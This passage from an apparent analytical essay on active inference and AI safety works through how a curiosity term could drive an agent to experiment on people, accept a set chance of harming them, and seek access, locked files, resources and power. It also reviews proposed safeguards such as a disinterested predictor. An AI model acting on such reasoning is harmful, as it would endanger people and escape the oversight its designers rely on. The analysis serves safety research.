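The last row of the table shows how an active inference agent differs from an ordinary maximiser. The fact in that row is irrelevant to anything the agent will do, yet learning it improves the agent's score as much as learning where the prize is. The agent would therefore accept a loss elsewhere to learn it.

With the original T-maze preferences, a guaranteed reward that teaches the agent nothing scores 0.51. A neutral outcome that comes with the useless fact scores 0.94 − 0.69 = 0.25. The agent prefers the lower score, so it gives up the reward to learn the fact. The same exchange works at any level of preference, because the amount subtracted for the fact, 0.693 before rounding, is the natural logarithm of 2. At the ordinary setting of β, learning a fifty-fifty fact is just enough to make up for a guaranteed outcome that is half as probable under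 the agent's preferences. Ten such facts make up for an outcome about a thousand times less probable.

Once its task is finished, an ordinary maximiser has little left to learn that would affect its decisions, but a curious agent can still improve its score by learning about something else. Defenders of built-in curiosity can reply that in many tasks the most informative observation is also the most useful one, but that helps only while the task lasts.

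Bostrom describes how an ordinary maximiser might also fail to stop. An agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so after making them it could keep counting and testing them, and acquire more resources to do so. Each test would be worth less than the one before, so even a small penalty for each test could eventually make the agent stop, but without one it would continue as long as it had nothing better to do.

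Curiosity changes what such an agent does next. If it is 99.9% sure of its count, a perfect recount is expected to yield only about 0.008 nats of information. Learning whether an unrelated claim is true, when the agent gives it even odds, would yield almost ninety times as much. The agent would soon leave the paperclips alone and turn to whatever else it was unsure about, in parts of the world unrelated to its task.

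Supporters are right that curiosity fades as uncertainty shrinks if a question stays answered, but the answers to many questions keep changing. Suppose someone tosses a coin under a cup every minute, and the agent's model treats the result of each toss as a new hidden state. Lifting the cup yields 0.693 nats of information about that state every time, however long the agent has been doing it. If the model instead treats the coin as noise in the agent's sensor, lifting the cup yields no information about hidden states. Both models predict the same heads and tails, so whether the agent ever loses interest depends on a modelling decision that its designer might make without thinking about safety.

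Bostrom lists scientific curiosity and benevolent concern for others among the values that people associate with wisdom but that a superintelligence need not share. An active inference agent gets a form of curiosity from its formula, but it gets concern for others only if someone puts that into its preferences.

### From looking to experimenting

Many questions cannot be answered by observation alone, which gives a curious agent a reason to interfere. Suppose an agent watches an office where people leave soon after an alarm sounds. If the alarm always sounds at closing time, watching will never show whether people leave because of the alarm or because the working day is over. The agent could find out by setting off the alarm at eleven in the morning, which would be the probing that Feldbaum described, applied to people.

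In the previous section's example, the assistant asked its user a question instead of guessing. That example assumed the answer would be as informative as the user's reaction to the finished work, but people often cannot say accurately what they would do. Suppose an agent is evenly unsure whether a particular person would follow an improper order under pressure, and that people predict their own behaviour correctly 70% of the time. Asking the person yields 0.08 nats of information, while putting them under pressure yields 0.69.

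The agent will run the test if doing so adds less than 0.61 nats of expected penalty. With the T-maze preferences, where asking is neutral and harming the person has a preference of 0.01, the agent would accept up to about a 17% chance of harm. Without the information term, it would ask or do nothing at any level of risk, unless the result could help it later. A stronger aversion to harm would lower that limit, but the information term is the same for a volunteer as for someone who never agreed to take part.

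Alignment theorists have long used similar examples about agents with ordinary goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) repeats Soares's example of a highly capable AI system directed to cure cancer, which might kidnap people to use as test subjects or build robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. This agent experiments because the results would help it achieve an admirable goal. A curious agent could have a reason to do the same experiments even if no one had asked it to cure anything, and could continue after finding a cure.

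This argument shows that an agent would have a motive. As in the T-maze, how often it would act on that motive depends on its preferences and on whether it can get the same information more safely, such as from medical records.

### Instruments, access and computing power

An agent that plans several steps ahead has a reason to improve its means of learning. Corva's agent on a line stayed where its sensor was least noisy. If it could also buy or build a better sensor, or take one from somebody else, it could accept a penalty now to get more information on every later step. The same reasoning applies to passwords, locked rooms and network connections, because a policy such as "get access, then read" yields the information at its second step.

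The information gain can be very large. Suppose each bit of a locked thousand-byte file records a separate hidden state in the agent's model, and the agent thinks each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Reading the file would give the agent 8,000 bits of information, or about 5,545 nats. If the agent has no preference about what the file contains, that is enough to offset the 13.8-nat penalty on a one-in-a-million outcome about 400 times over.

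Supporters presented that penalty as a strong safeguard, and in a small maze it is one. An agent that knows its world has eight hidden states can learn at most 2.08 nats about which one it is in, so no observation of its current state could outweigh a penalty of 13.8 nats. As designers give agents larger models, the amount an agent can learn grows, while the penalty for any particular outcome stays at the value the designers set. Safety results from small mazes may therefore not carry over to larger systems, even if the formula is the same.

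Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the more familiar drive for resources mathematically. They divide a universe into regions and let an agent spend resources on actions in each. The agent cares about the final state of only some regions. Extra resources only add to the actions it can take, so they never make its best plan worse. The reasoning resembles that of Good's theorem, in which extra evidence only adds to the plans an agent can follow. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent will tend to take resources from regions it doesn't care about, including regions where people live, unless its goals give it a specific reason to leave them alone.

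The agent in this model knows exactly how its universe works, so it doesn't need to seek information. If it is indifferent to a region that contains no resources worth taking, it has no reason to go there. A curious agent could still enter such a region to find out what is there, so its indifference offers less protection.

Computing power is a harder case than sensors or access. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. The information term that makes an active inference agent curious does not directly reward this behaviour. Expected free energy measures information from observations, and it assumes an agent that draws every conclusion from its evidence at once. Such an agent would learn nothing from a proof or from more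 time to think.

Real agents can only approximate this. More computing power would let them learn more from each observation and plan further ahead, so like agents with other goals, they would have an instrumental reason to acquire it. The formula therefore gives them a direct reason to seek better sensors and wider access, but only an indirect reason to seek computing power.

### Whether curiosity is itself a drive for power

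Some alignment writers go further and equate instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy. They reason that an agent with no fixed planning horizon can keep improving its score by learning to plan further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably. Gaining these abilities is an instrumentally convergent goal because they would help the agent whatever it preferred.

The equation goes too far, because expected free energy depends partly on the agent's preferences. Two agents with opposite preferences can both minimise it while working against each other, and an agent that preferred above all to be switched off could lower it by switching itself off. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that built-in curiosity gives active inference agents, whatever their goals, one of the tendencies that instrumental convergence predicts, and gives it to them from the start. The information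 term contains no preferences, so it is identical for any two agents with the same model and beliefs.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, try to show that curiosity also leads directly to power-seeking. Earlier theorists usually explained power-seeking as a way to secure future reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that an agent would seek power to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open, even if doing so brought no reward advantage. They warn that this would apply to an AI scientist that pursued the truth out of curiosity.

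Their argument concerns AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learning agent that considers every computable environment, weighs each by the evidence and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI in full. A variant called Self-AIXI avoids the exhaustive search by learning to predict its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term that penalises it for the gap between its predicted policy and the optimal one. They then connect this gap to empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its future states. Their central equation is, in words,

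variational empowerment = empowerment − policy gap

As the agent learns, its predictions approach the optimal policy and the gap shrinks to zero. Variational empowerment, an approximation of empowerment, therefore rises to its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi also match the same expression, with its sign reversed, to part of a free energy. They conclude that an agent that minimises free energy is curious and maximises empowerment, and will therefore seek out states where it has many options.

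The weak step is the one from curiosity to empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi treat the two as the same drive, but they measure different things:

epistemic value = information that observations carry about hidden states

empowerment = the most information that actions can carry about future states

How much an agent can learn and how much it can control are both amounts of information measured in nats, so they are easy to confuse. But an agent can have a lot of either one and none of the other. For example, an astronomer can learn a great deal about distant stars but can't control them. The free energy in Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation relates actions to the histories that follow them. It has no separate hidden states for the agent to learn about and no distribution of preferred outcomes, so it differs from the expected free energy that defines an active inference agent's curiosity.

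An agent in a room with eight buttons and eight lamps gains empowerment as it runs out of things to learn. Each button lights a different lamp, but at first the agent doesn't know which button lights which lamp. Its actions therefore carry no information about which lamp will light, and by its own estimate its empowerment over the next step is zero. It expects to learn 2.08 nats about the wiring from the first press and 1.95 from the second. After seven presses it can work out the last connection and has gained 10.6 nats in all. Its empowerment is now 2.08 nats, because it can light any lamp it chooses. At this point an agent driven by curiosity alone has no further reason to stay in the room, while one driven by empowerment has more reason to stay than it had before.

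Another problem is that the equation maximises over the distributions the agent might use to approximate the optimal policy, while the agent's situation stays the same. When the gap closes, the agent has become good at predicting what an optimal agent would do, but it has not necessarily moved to a place where it has more control. If none of the eight buttons worked, the gap could still close, and variational empowerment would then reach its maximum value of zero.

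Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate their conclusion with an agent that chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward. The agent has many possible actions and partial knowledge in the first region, and fewer actions and less information in the second. They expect an empowerment-seeking agent to prefer the first. But the regions differ in both control and knowledge, and an active inference agent might well prefer the second if it had more to learn there.

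The paper contains no experiments, and Hayashi and Takahashi describe its results as primarily conceptual. They assume that computing power is unlimited, that the agent's hypotheses already include its actual environment, and that the agent can calculate its own empowerment.

The lamp example does support a less direct route from curiosity to power. The agent gained control over the room by learning how it works, without seeking control. Control can also help an agent learn, just as being able to move a telescope lets someone see more of the sky. A curious agent therefore has instrumental reasons to seek power, as agents with many other goals do. Its goal may be particularly demanding, because there is always more to find out in a world that keeps changing.

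Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, treats curiosity and empowerment (the drive for control) as separate parts of agency and assigns each instrumental goal on a list to one or both. Acquiring resources and avoiding interference fall under empowerment alone, self-preservation requires both, and self-improvement could come from either. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and Kapelko says that the underlying definition of agency rests on weak formal grounds. The paper also defines curiosity as a reward for prediction error, which differs from expected information gain because an agent rewarded for prediction error could stay interested in pure noise. Even so, the sorting counts against merging the two drives, because it attributes acquiring resources to empowerment and not to curiosity.

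### Leaving the drive out

If a drive for information is dangerous, designers could try to build a capable system without one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose something close to this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to prevent AI systems from developing any goals that their designers did not specify, not just curiosity. This is a change of approach for Gavenčiak, who co-wrote both this paper and the proposal by Da Costa and colleagues for agents that are curious about people.

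The central part of Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed collection of data. The collection distinguishes facts from reports, so "someone claimed X" does not count as an observation of X. The Predictor can forecast what agents will do and what its own answers would lead to, but its training must never reward it for the effects of its answers. They call such training consequence-invariant and the resulting Predictor disinterested, because it has no stake in what happens after it answers.

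They consider the objection that a system trained to predict well might learn to influence the world it predicts, for example by manipulating what data people collect next. They reply that this would not increase the Predictor's reward, because each training run uses a fixed dataset. If people later observe the effects of its answers, they can add those observations to a larger dataset for a new run, but the observations cannot serve as a reward in the current one.

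Adding an information term to the Predictor would undo this arrangement if training rewarded the Predictor's answers for the observations they brought about. The Predictor could then earn more reward by giving whichever answer led people to run the most informative experiment, even if a different answer was more accurate. Active inference agents are supposed to choose actions for what they will reveal. Wen and others count this property as a safety feature, but Bengio and colleagues' training rules exclude it.

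They back their design with a theorem, which bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ enrichment × initial fraction

The initial fraction is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors whose errors are of similar overall size. Enrichment is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the initial fraction is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, and that enrichment is small because nothing in the training signal points towards harm. They cannot compute either number directly. The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra if enrichment has a limit, so its force depends on whether these two arguments are right.

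Bengio and colleagues also address the objection that a predictor which never investigates anything might be safe but uncompetitive. Capable systems have to run experiments, search databases and ask targeted questions. The researchers would give this work to people or to separate software, which they call the scaffold, whose rules people can read and audit. Before the scaffold releases an answer or takes an action, the Predictor estimates how much doing so would raise the probability of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer or takes a safer course.

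Their rules for tool use let the system look something up only to reduce its error on the question someone has just asked, and use the result only as evidence for the answer. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its success should be measured by better predictions, never by the effects of those predictions on the world.

A component of that kind would still seek information to answer a question that a person had posed, whereas an active inference agent can pursue anything its model leaves uncertain. This difference would protect against an agent studying something irrelevant. It would protect less against harmful ways of answering the question. The most accurate answer to a question about people might come from an experiment on them, and the system would depend on its harm estimates and written rules to refuse to run it. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built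 around the Predictor to future work, so their theorem does not cover the component that would decide which experiments to run.

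## The case that the curiosity term is a design choice, not a fixed property

Bengio and colleagues would avoid a drive for information by building something other than an active inference agent. Designers who prefer active inference can also avoid it by weakening the curiosity term, replacing it, or giving the agent a model of the world in which the term never affects a choice. This supports a third position in the dispute, that the label "active inference" is not enough to predict how curious an agent will be. Wen's claim that such agents are inherently safer, and the opposing claim that they come with a dangerous drive, would then each be true of some designs and false of others.

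Some active inference researchers would object that the theory leaves designers no choice. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) reconstruct this argument. According to the theory, everything an agent does minimises free energy, so to be consistent it must believe that its future actions will too. Since it has not yet made future observations, it has to minimise the free energy it expects. If this argument worked, curiosity would follow from the theory's basic principle, whereas designers of other agents have to add it by hand.

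### Where the curiosity term comes from

Millidge and colleagues accept that an agent might minimise free energy into the future, but they find that this does not make it curious. When an agent perceives something, its free energy is

free energy = D( Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s) ) − E[ ln P(o | s) ]

where Q(s) is its belief before the observation and Q(s | o) its belief afterwards. The agent lowers its free energy by finding beliefs that explain the observation, but it pays for every change of belief. That charge keeps it from reading too much into a single observation.

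To plan, the agent averages this quantity over the observations it might make and replaces some of its predictions with its preferences. Millidge and colleagues call the result the free energy of the future. The average change of belief, which is the expected information gain, still adds to this free energy, so an agent that minimised it would pursue its preferences while learning as little as possible.

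They consider this the natural extension because it keeps two properties of ordinary free energy. It measures how far the agent's updated beliefs diverge from a model, and it cannot fall below the agent's expected surprise, which here is the average of −ln C(o), so minimizing it limits surprise. The expected free energy can fall below expected surprise, so minimizing it does not guarantee that limit. In the T-maze, looking at the cue has an expected free energy of 0.25 even though the neutral outcome carries a penalty of 0.94, and the curiosity term accounts for the whole difference. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) applies the same two tests and reaches the same conclusion.

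The two quantities look almost identical when written out:

free energy of the future = E[ ln Q(s | o, π) ] − E[ ln C(o, s) ]

expected free energy = E[ ln Q(s | π) ] − E[ ln C(o, s) ]

C(o, s) is a target for observations and hidden states together. The free energy of the future contains the agent's updated belief where the expected free energy contains its earlier belief. Subtracting one from the other leaves the information gain, so

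expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that curiosity is present in the expected free energy "by construction".

They are on firmer ground when they say that the natural extension does not reward learning than when they say that it punishes learning. A designer has to build the target C(o, s) out of the agent's preferences, and there is more than one way to do so. One way multiplies the preferences by the agent's updated belief about the state, and another multiplies them by its earlier belief. Suppose the agent has the T-maze preferences and they are the same in every hidden state. Staying put then scores 0.94 in every case, but the score for looking at the cue varies:

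| How the designer builds the target | Free energy of the future | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences × updated belief | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Preferences × earlier belief | 1.63 | 0.94 |

The agent has a reason to look in only one of the four cases. It is indifferent in two and avoids looking in the remaining one. Its curiosity depends on the choice of formula and on how its preferences enter it.

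Some engineers describe the term similarly. Van de Laar and colleagues write that the expected free energy is "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior". Millidge and colleagues do not object to using it, but they encourage researchers to try other objectives, including the free energy of the expected future, which Tschantz and colleagues tested on control problems. Millidge and colleagues also limit their result to models that treat time as a series of separate steps. They think ideal exploration might still follow from a model that connects many steps and includes the agent's own learning.

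Champion and colleagues found four formulations of the expected free energy in the literature and tried to derive all four from one starting point. They can recover all four if they start from risk over observations plus ambiguity, but nobody has rigorously justified that starting point, and it restricts the preferences an agent can have. Starting from risk over hidden states plus ambiguity has a justification, but they can then recover only two of the four, and neither is the formulation with an explicit information gain.

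### Derivations that keep the term

Defenders have replied with arguments from physics and engineering. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) starts from a system that has settled into a steady state, such as an organism that keeps its temperature and chemistry within bounds. It proves that a policy's expected free energy is an upper bound on how surprising that policy would be for such a system. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the expected free energy "a fairly universal objective function" for the paths such systems are most likely to take.

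The proof assumes that the agent's predictions have converged to the steady state. A later version assumes that future actions and observations are equally unpredictable. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, considers it an open question whether real environments meet that condition. Champion and colleagues note that one attempt to unify the formulations applies only to systems without random fluctuations. Even if all these conditions hold for organisms, a programmer can give a robot any objective, whether or not the robot resembles a system in a steady state.

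De Vries and colleagues prove that an agent can plan by expected free energy while minimising only ordinary free energy, if the designer adds two kinds of prior to the agent's model. Preference priors encode what the agent wants, and epistemic priors favour informative actions and states. The free energy of the enlarged model then equals the average expected free energy of the agent's policies plus a penalty for changing its beliefs. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) extends the result to models with many time steps, and finds that this planning is no more complex to compute than ordinary inference on the same model.

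The theorem answers the complaint that active inference needs one objective for perceiving and another for planning. It does not show that curiosity is unavoidable, because the agent's curiosity comes from epistemic priors that the designer chose for that purpose. The designer still decides whether to make the agent curious, but does so by choosing the model's priors rather than the objective.

Many designers may never deliberately choose whether to include the curiosity term. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part I* (2023) treats the expected free energy as the most common of several possible objectives, and reports that most active inference software uses it, including SPM and PyMDP. Someone who builds an agent with these packages gets the curiosity term by default.

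### When the term cannot affect a choice

An agent can have the full curiosity term in its objective and still never act on it. Suppose an agent moves along a line. Its prediction of its next position has variance Σ, and its sensor adds noise with variance R. The information it expects from its next observation is

information gain = ½ ln( 1 + Σ / R )

The information gain does not depend on the agent's position. Pushing the agent left or right changes where it expects to be but does not change either variance. Every push therefore yields the same information, so the curiosity term does not affect which push the agent chooses.

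*On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models* (Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries, 2021) proves this for models of any size in which actions add to the state and all noise is Gaussian. In one test, moving the agent ten times as far did not change how much information it expected to gain. Only the precision of the movement mattered, because a less precise push left the agent less sure of its position, with more to find out. Engineers widely use linear models with Gaussian noise, so the exception covers many practical controllers.

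Koudahl and colleagues also considered actions that multiply the state, which can stretch or shrink the agent's uncertainty, so the information gain does vary between actions. But they point out that the expected free energy can also be written as risk plus ambiguity, and that ambiguity in these models depends only on the sensor noise. Since only risk varies between actions, they conclude that an agent minimising the full expected free energy has no drive to explore "under any circumstances".

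That conclusion is too strong. Ambiguity is also constant in the T-maze, at zero for every policy, yet the agent still looks at the cue because of what it will learn. The risk term contains part of the information gain, so constant ambiguity doesn't mean curiosity has no effect. A small linear example confirms this. An agent believes that its state has mean 0 and variance 1, its sensor noise has variance 1, and it prefers observations with mean 0 and variance 5. It can leave the state alone or double it.

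| Action | Expected penalty | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the state alone | 1.92 | 0.35 | 1.58 |
| Double the state | 2.22 | 0.80 | 1.42 |

(Rounding again accounts for a stray hundredth.)

The agent doubles the state, but without the curiosity term it would leave it unchanged. The result of Koudahl and colleagues therefore holds for actions that add to the state. For actions that multiply the state, it shows only that one can write the same score without mentioning information.

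Corva found a smaller change that restores curiosity even when actions only add to the state. The sensor's noise has to depend on the agent's position, as in the first section's example of a sensor that grows less reliable with distance. R then changes with position, so moving changes the information gain. Corva proved that this is enough whenever the agent can reach places with different amounts of noise and its sensor outputs a single number. If the sensor outputs several numbers, a gain in one channel can, in rare cases, exactly cancel a loss in another. The proof covers agents that approximate their beliefs with Gaussian distributions, as agents in most of this literature do, but it doesn't establish how far these agents depart from exact inference.

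Corva also ran two agents with identical objectives in a continuous version of the T-maze. In one agent's model, the cue was less noisy from nearby, while in the other's, the noise was the same everywhere. Both agents expected the reward to be in the arm that contained the cue, so both set off towards that arm. The first agent read the cue, learned that the reward was in the other arm, and crossed the maze, while the second stayed where it was.

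When Corva moved the cue out of the way, the first agent's pull towards it was 1.72 nats, but its pull towards the expected reward was 4.49. Because the agent planned only one step ahead, it still moved towards the reward first, despite its curiosity. Corva concludes that curiosity in models of this kind comes from the agent's model of its sensor rather than from its objective, and warns that modellers often make the noise constant out of habit or because their software does so by default.

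### What an ordinary planner already does

Even where curiosity changes an agent's choices, it may not make the agent fundamentally different from one that maximises reward. Wei, who works at VERSES, compares how the two plan. The best possible reward maximiser accounts for what it will learn along the way by considering plans in which later actions depend on what it sees. The standard active inference agent considers fixed sequences of actions, as if it would learn nothing before the end, but it gets a bonus for information.

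The two-step T-maze shows how the bonus makes up for the cruder planning. The table gives the scores of agents with and without the curiosity term:

| Plans the agent considers | Curiosity term | Stay put twice | Best plan that starts with a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences | No | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Fixed sequences | Yes | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Plans that depend on what it sees | No | 1.88 | 1.45 |
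| Plans that depend on what it sees | Yes | 1.88 | 0.76 |

In this maze, the curiosity term leads a simple planner to do what a better planner would do without it. An agent that considers only fixed sequences of actions has no reason to look at the cue unless it has the term. With the term, it looks and can then plan again and enter the correct arm. An agent with flexible plans looks even without the term, because the cue will help it get the reward.

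Wei generalises this with a theorem about how far each agent falls short of the best possible one. Let I be the average information gain per step when the best possible planner acts. Then

shortfall without the curiosity term ≤ A + B × I

shortfall with the curiosity term ≤ A + (B − K) × I

A reflects how far the agents' choices differ from the best ones. B and K depend on how far ahead the agents plan, and B also depends on the size of the rewards. Wei describes the result as showing that the expected free energy approximates the ideal policy through the value of information.

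The theorem is weaker evidence for this than the maze. It compares two upper limits, and an agent with a lower limit can still perform worse. The improvement is also small. With the T-maze's largest penalty of 4.61, K is about 2.4% of B for a planning horizon of about ten steps and about 0.2% for a horizon of about a hundred.

The proof also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information. An agent with only eight hidden states to tell apart can learn at most 2.08 nats, so it could hardly meet this condition twice unless the world kept changing. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and points out that in many tasks the uncertainty soon disappears and all three kinds of agent behave almost alike.

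Wei's comparison shows that one can describe an active inference agent as maximising a reward, if the reward depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the state of the world. Reinforcement learning researchers already use such rewards, for example to make a robot explore an area. The objection in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* to value functions of states therefore does not apply to all reward maximisers.

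Wei also points out that the bonus can distract a curious agent from its task, because the agent gets its largest bonuses where it is most uncertain. By Good's theorem, an ordinary planner has no reason to prefer being uncertain. If the curious agent also has flexible plans, it no longer needs the bonus to make up for poor planning, so the bonus only adds to what the ideal reward maximiser would do.

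How much this matters depends on how the designer turns rewards into preferences. If R(o) is the reward for an outcome, the designer can set the preferences in proportion to exp( λR(o) ), where λ is a positive number. The agent then acts as if its objective were

expected reward + (1/λ) × information gain

so 1/λ plays the part of the curiosity coefficient. Multiplying every reward by ten makes no difference to an ordinary reward maximiser's choices, but it cuts an active inference agent's curiosity to a tenth of its former weight. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves a related result for the limit in which λ grows without bound. If its inferences are exact, a standard active inference agent then maximises reward one step ahead but not further, while an agent with a recursive form of planning does so over any finite number of steps.

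### Other drives in the same place

A designer can also replace the expected free energy with a different drive and keep the rest of active inference. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) separate four things that descriptions of active inference usually combine: how the agent forms beliefs, how it approximates them, how it selects actions, and what objective it uses to evaluate them. They find that the other three still work when the objective is changed.

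Their replacements include empowerment, predictive information (how much an agent's past observations help predict its future ones) and a drive to learn about the environment. These drives can conflict, as knowledge seeking and empowerment did in the room with eight buttons and eight lamps, even in agents that use the same model and update their beliefs in the same way. Biehl and colleagues show how to build such agents but leave comparing their behaviour to later research.

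Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, treat the expected free energy itself as a set of parts. They give their agent no preferences among outcomes, remove its curiosity about hidden states, keep its curiosity about how the world works, and add a penalty of their own:

score = information about parameters − w × unpredictability of the next state

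The designer chooses the weight w. The agent explores what it has not yet learned, and once it has learned its surroundings, it favours actions with predictable results. Furutanpey and Dustdar designed the agent to handle two small grid worlds: a maze that rewards exploration, and a field of randomly moving butterflies that an agent rewarded for prediction errors would keep watching.

How to measure curiosity was also a design choice. The first option considered was the disagreement among several learned estimates, but the estimates became so similar that their disagreement was close to 10⁻⁷. The working agent instead counts how often it has tried each action in each situation. The agent avoids some unpredictable situations, as supporters of active inference hope, but it has no preferences that could make it avoid a harmful experiment with a predictable result.

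### What this means for the safety and hazard claims

A designer who worries about curiosity can strengthen one kind of protection by raising λ. In the earlier example of testing a person under pressure, tripling λ lowers the chance of harm that the agent would accept from about 17% to about 6%, because every difference in penalty triples while the value of the information stays the same. Anyone arguing that curiosity is a hazard therefore needs to specify how strong the agent's preferences are relative to its curiosity, which the formula alone doesn't determine.

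Raising λ also undermines part of the safety case, because it brings the agent closer to the reward maximiser with which Wen contrasts it. If the agent's preferences are mistaken, it pursues them more strictly. Sajid and colleagues showed that removing the curiosity term altogether leaves an agent that maximises expected utility. Wen cannot credit active inference with both a strong drive to check beliefs and a weak drive to acquire information, because the same term produces both drives.

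Removing the curiosity term would not stop an agent from seeking information. Designers can choose whether an agent values information for its own sake, but Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments that agents seek information as a means to other goals would still apply.

A designer's choice also may not last. Corva's agents received a fixed description of their sensors, and Corva leaves open whether an agent would become curious by learning from data how its sensor noise varies. If so, an agent could start without effective curiosity and acquire it during use, without any change to its objective. Inspecting the objective would not reveal the change in behavior, because the curiosity term would have been there from the start. A tester would have to compare how much information the agent expects from each available action, and repeat the comparison as the agent's model changes.

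## Whether curiosity corrects errors, and what the learning costs

An agent that takes only the actions that look best under its current beliefs may never see the evidence that those beliefs are wrong. Supporters of built-in curiosity expect it to prevent this, because a curious agent has a reason to try actions that look unpromising. But some actions look unpromising because they are bad, and an agent that tries them learns this by bringing about the bad outcome.

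### Agents that learn only while pursuing a goal

In 2020 Tschantz, Seth and Buckley simulated chemotaxis, the way bacteria find food by following changes in a chemical's concentration. The simulated bacteria had to learn how their movements affected what they sensed. Those that only pursued their goal could settle on a poor model, while those that also sought information avoided this. Sajid and colleagues cite this work to argue more generally that an agent pursuing only its preferences confines itself to particular parts of its environment. Such an agent therefore collects little evidence against its first guesses.

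Sajid and colleagues compared three agents in a T-maze over 50 trials. One maximised expected utility, another maximised information gain, and the third minimised expected free energy, which combines the two. Each agent controlled a simulated mouse that started in the centre and could move twice. The cheese was in the left or right arm, and the mouse could not leave either of those arms once it had entered. A cue in the lower arm showed where the cheese was.

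The agent that maximised information went to the cue and then stayed there or returned to the centre, because once it knew where the cheese was, fetching it would provide no more information. The agent that maximised utility was indifferent between visiting the cue and waiting in the centre, so it did each about half the time, and after waiting it could only guess where the cheese was. The agent that maximised both information and utility visited the cue and then fetched the cheese on every trial, and it scored highest.

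This setup favours curiosity because all three agents chose among ten fixed sequences of moves. Wei's analysis implies that a planner whose second move could depend on the cue would have visited the cue without a curiosity term.

The agents also could not carry knowledge from one trial to the next, although the cheese changed arms only four times. Sajid and colleagues gave 5 points for reaching the cheese after visiting the cue, 10 for going straight to the cheese and −10 for entering a wrong arm. An agent that always checked the cue would score 250. An agent that checked once and then went wherever the cheese had last been would score 415, but it would enter the wrong arm four times. Whether constant checking is worth the lower score depends on how bad those four mistakes are.

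In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) tested curiosity in simulated robots controlled by neural networks. The robots learned to obey commands such as touching the top of the yellow pillar. They trained on 60 of 180 possible commands and were tested on the other 120. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with curiosity succeeded on 85.1% of the unfamiliar commands, compared with 41% for robots without it. After 120,000 rounds, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity is not strictly necessary for this kind of learning but makes it much faster.

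Another experiment swapped the meanings of two commands. A robot told to watch the magenta pillar had to go near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of the ten robots had some early success with these exceptions, then did worse as they applied the general pattern to them, and later recovered. At the end, success on the swapped commands ranged from 5% to 90% and averaged 51%.

These robots corrected an error, but the experiment compared them with robots that had no exceptions to learn, not with robots that lacked curiosity. A tutor's voice also helped them by naming the goal they had just achieved. Their curiosity differed from the standard kind because the reward depended on how much an observation had actually changed the robot's beliefs, and a separate reward encouraged varied movement. Partway through training, the robots often seemed to play instead of following the command, which is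 a mild form of the drawback curiosity can have.

### A proof that enough curiosity leads to the truth

The proof by Li and colleagues that enough curiosity corrects an agent's beliefs concerns an agent that repeatedly picks an experiment and observes the result in order to identify an unknown quantity that never changes. It picks the experiment with the highest value of

β × expected information gain − expected penalty

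This is the expected free energy with its sign reversed. The penalty is the agent's estimate of how far a result falls short of the desired one, and it is never negative.

One of the theorem's three conditions is that the agent's initial uncertainty must be finite. For example, an agent that starts with eight equally likely hypotheses has an initial uncertainty of ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

The agent also has to be curious enough. At every step, at least one available experiment must satisfy

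β ≥ expected penalty / expected information gain

Suppose a gentle test has a penalty of 0.1 and yields 0.05 nats of information, while a rough test has a penalty of 1 and settles a fifty-fifty question, which yields about 0.69 nats. The ratios of penalty to information are 2 and 1.44, so a β of 1.5 meets the condition, but an agent with that β runs the rough test. The condition requires only that some experiment be worth its penalty to the agent, and that experiment can be harmful.

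Li and colleagues call the remaining condition observational distinguishability. For the experiment the agent picks, the wrong hypotheses must predict a higher penalty than the true one. The average gap must be at least some amount A, and the guarantee is useful only if A is above zero.

This condition is more restrictive than its name suggests. Suppose an agent can find out whether a liquid is harmless or corrosive by dipping in a sensor, which a corrosive liquid would ruin. The condition holds only if the liquid is harmless, because only then does the wrong hypothesis predict the higher penalty. The theorem therefore covers an agent that is too pessimistic about the action it is about to take. Being too optimistic is more dangerous, and although an overoptimistic agent might learn from the ruined sensor, the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

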